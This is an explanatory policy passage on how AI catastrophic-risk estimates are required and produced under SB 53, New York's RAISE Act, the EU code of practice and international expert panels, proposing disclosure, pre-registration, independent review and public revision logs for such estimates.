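California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material",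 or require companies to publish a probability.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This may unintentionally make vague language safer for companies. A regulator would struggle to prove that "very low" was false, but could challenge "1 in 10,000" if internal documents gave 1 in 100.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar transparency rules. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, but they check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

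Transformer also describes a draft federal bill under which licensed auditors would judge whether a company's measures are adequate for catastrophic risks. That is a much better test, but the draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, and Transformer doubts that it will pass.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an estimate. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, such as loss of control. But they may express the estimate in words such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" might be acceptable. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

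Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires an account of benefits. Anthropic's August report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier AI company, but a company that volunteers such a section can choose which benefits to count. A law could require any company that cites benefits to forecast them for the same period and under the same conditions as the risks.

### What international panels can add

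More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers, not the governments, decide its content. The report describes disagreements among experts, including about how likely people are to lose control of AI, but gives no probability of its own. Bengio has warned publicly about extinction and founded a nonprofit to build safer AI. Readers should know this, just as they should know about company shareholdings, though it doesn't make him a bad choice.

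The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI with 40 members. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers both opportunities and risks, which is useful for comparing them, but it doesn't cover military uses. Its mandate doesn't require it to give probabilities, and it can't force companies to provide evidence. The United States, where most of the leading companies are based, voted against the appointments.

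The IPCC has a more demanding review process. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's scientific leadership selects them. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes both. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but also gives each country a chance to weaken the wording.

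Even this process let through a claim in 2007 that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Some reviewers had questioned it, and an independent inquiry later found that the authors hadn't dealt with their comments properly. The IPCC then adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

An AI panel should copy the climate panel's practice of publishing comments, but not its line-by-line approval. A full climate assessment takes five to seven years, and by then the AI models described in an estimate would be long out of date. A short yearly estimate with a month for public comments would be more useful. Members who disagree with the central figure should be able to publish their own figure and reasons beside it, because a sentence that all 40 members can accept may be too vague to use.

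### Safeguards for any producer

Everyone who gives a probability should disclose their employer, shares, grants and earlier public estimates. Institutes should disclose their funders too. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on reducing AI risk. The publisher can then show how the result changes when people with a particular interest are left out. For example, if four people with shares in AI companies say 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%, and six others say 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the median is 3.5% for the whole panel but 7.5% without the shareholders. Readers should see both figures, although the difference doesn't prove bias, because the shareholders may know more.

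The producer should publish the exact wording of its questions, the list of people it will ask and the rule for combining their answers before it collects any answers. It should also promise to publish the result whatever it is. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic changed the definitions of its risk thresholds between reports, and he expects AI companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some changes are improvements, but after any change the producer should report results under both the old and the new wording at least once, so that readers don't mistake a change of definition for a change in risk.

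The producer can publish each member's answer under a code instead of a name, because some company employees may give an honest number only if their employer can't identify them. If each person keeps the same code from year to year, readers can see whether the median fell because members changed their minds or because the most worried ones left.

A regulator or another independent body should choose the outside reviewer of the estimate, because a producer that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. The reviewer should also be free to publish an unfavourable verdict. METR set a good example with its review of Anthropic's February report. It published its original review alongside one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

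Whoever produces the estimate should keep a public record of revisions, with the date, the old and new figures, and the reason for each change. The reason should distinguish between new evidence about the world, a more capable model, a corrected mistake and a reworded question. For Anthropic's February rating on chemical and biological weapons, the entry would show the risk going from "very low" to "low" and give the reason, which is that the company discovered its filters had not been running on some of its platforms for 11 months.
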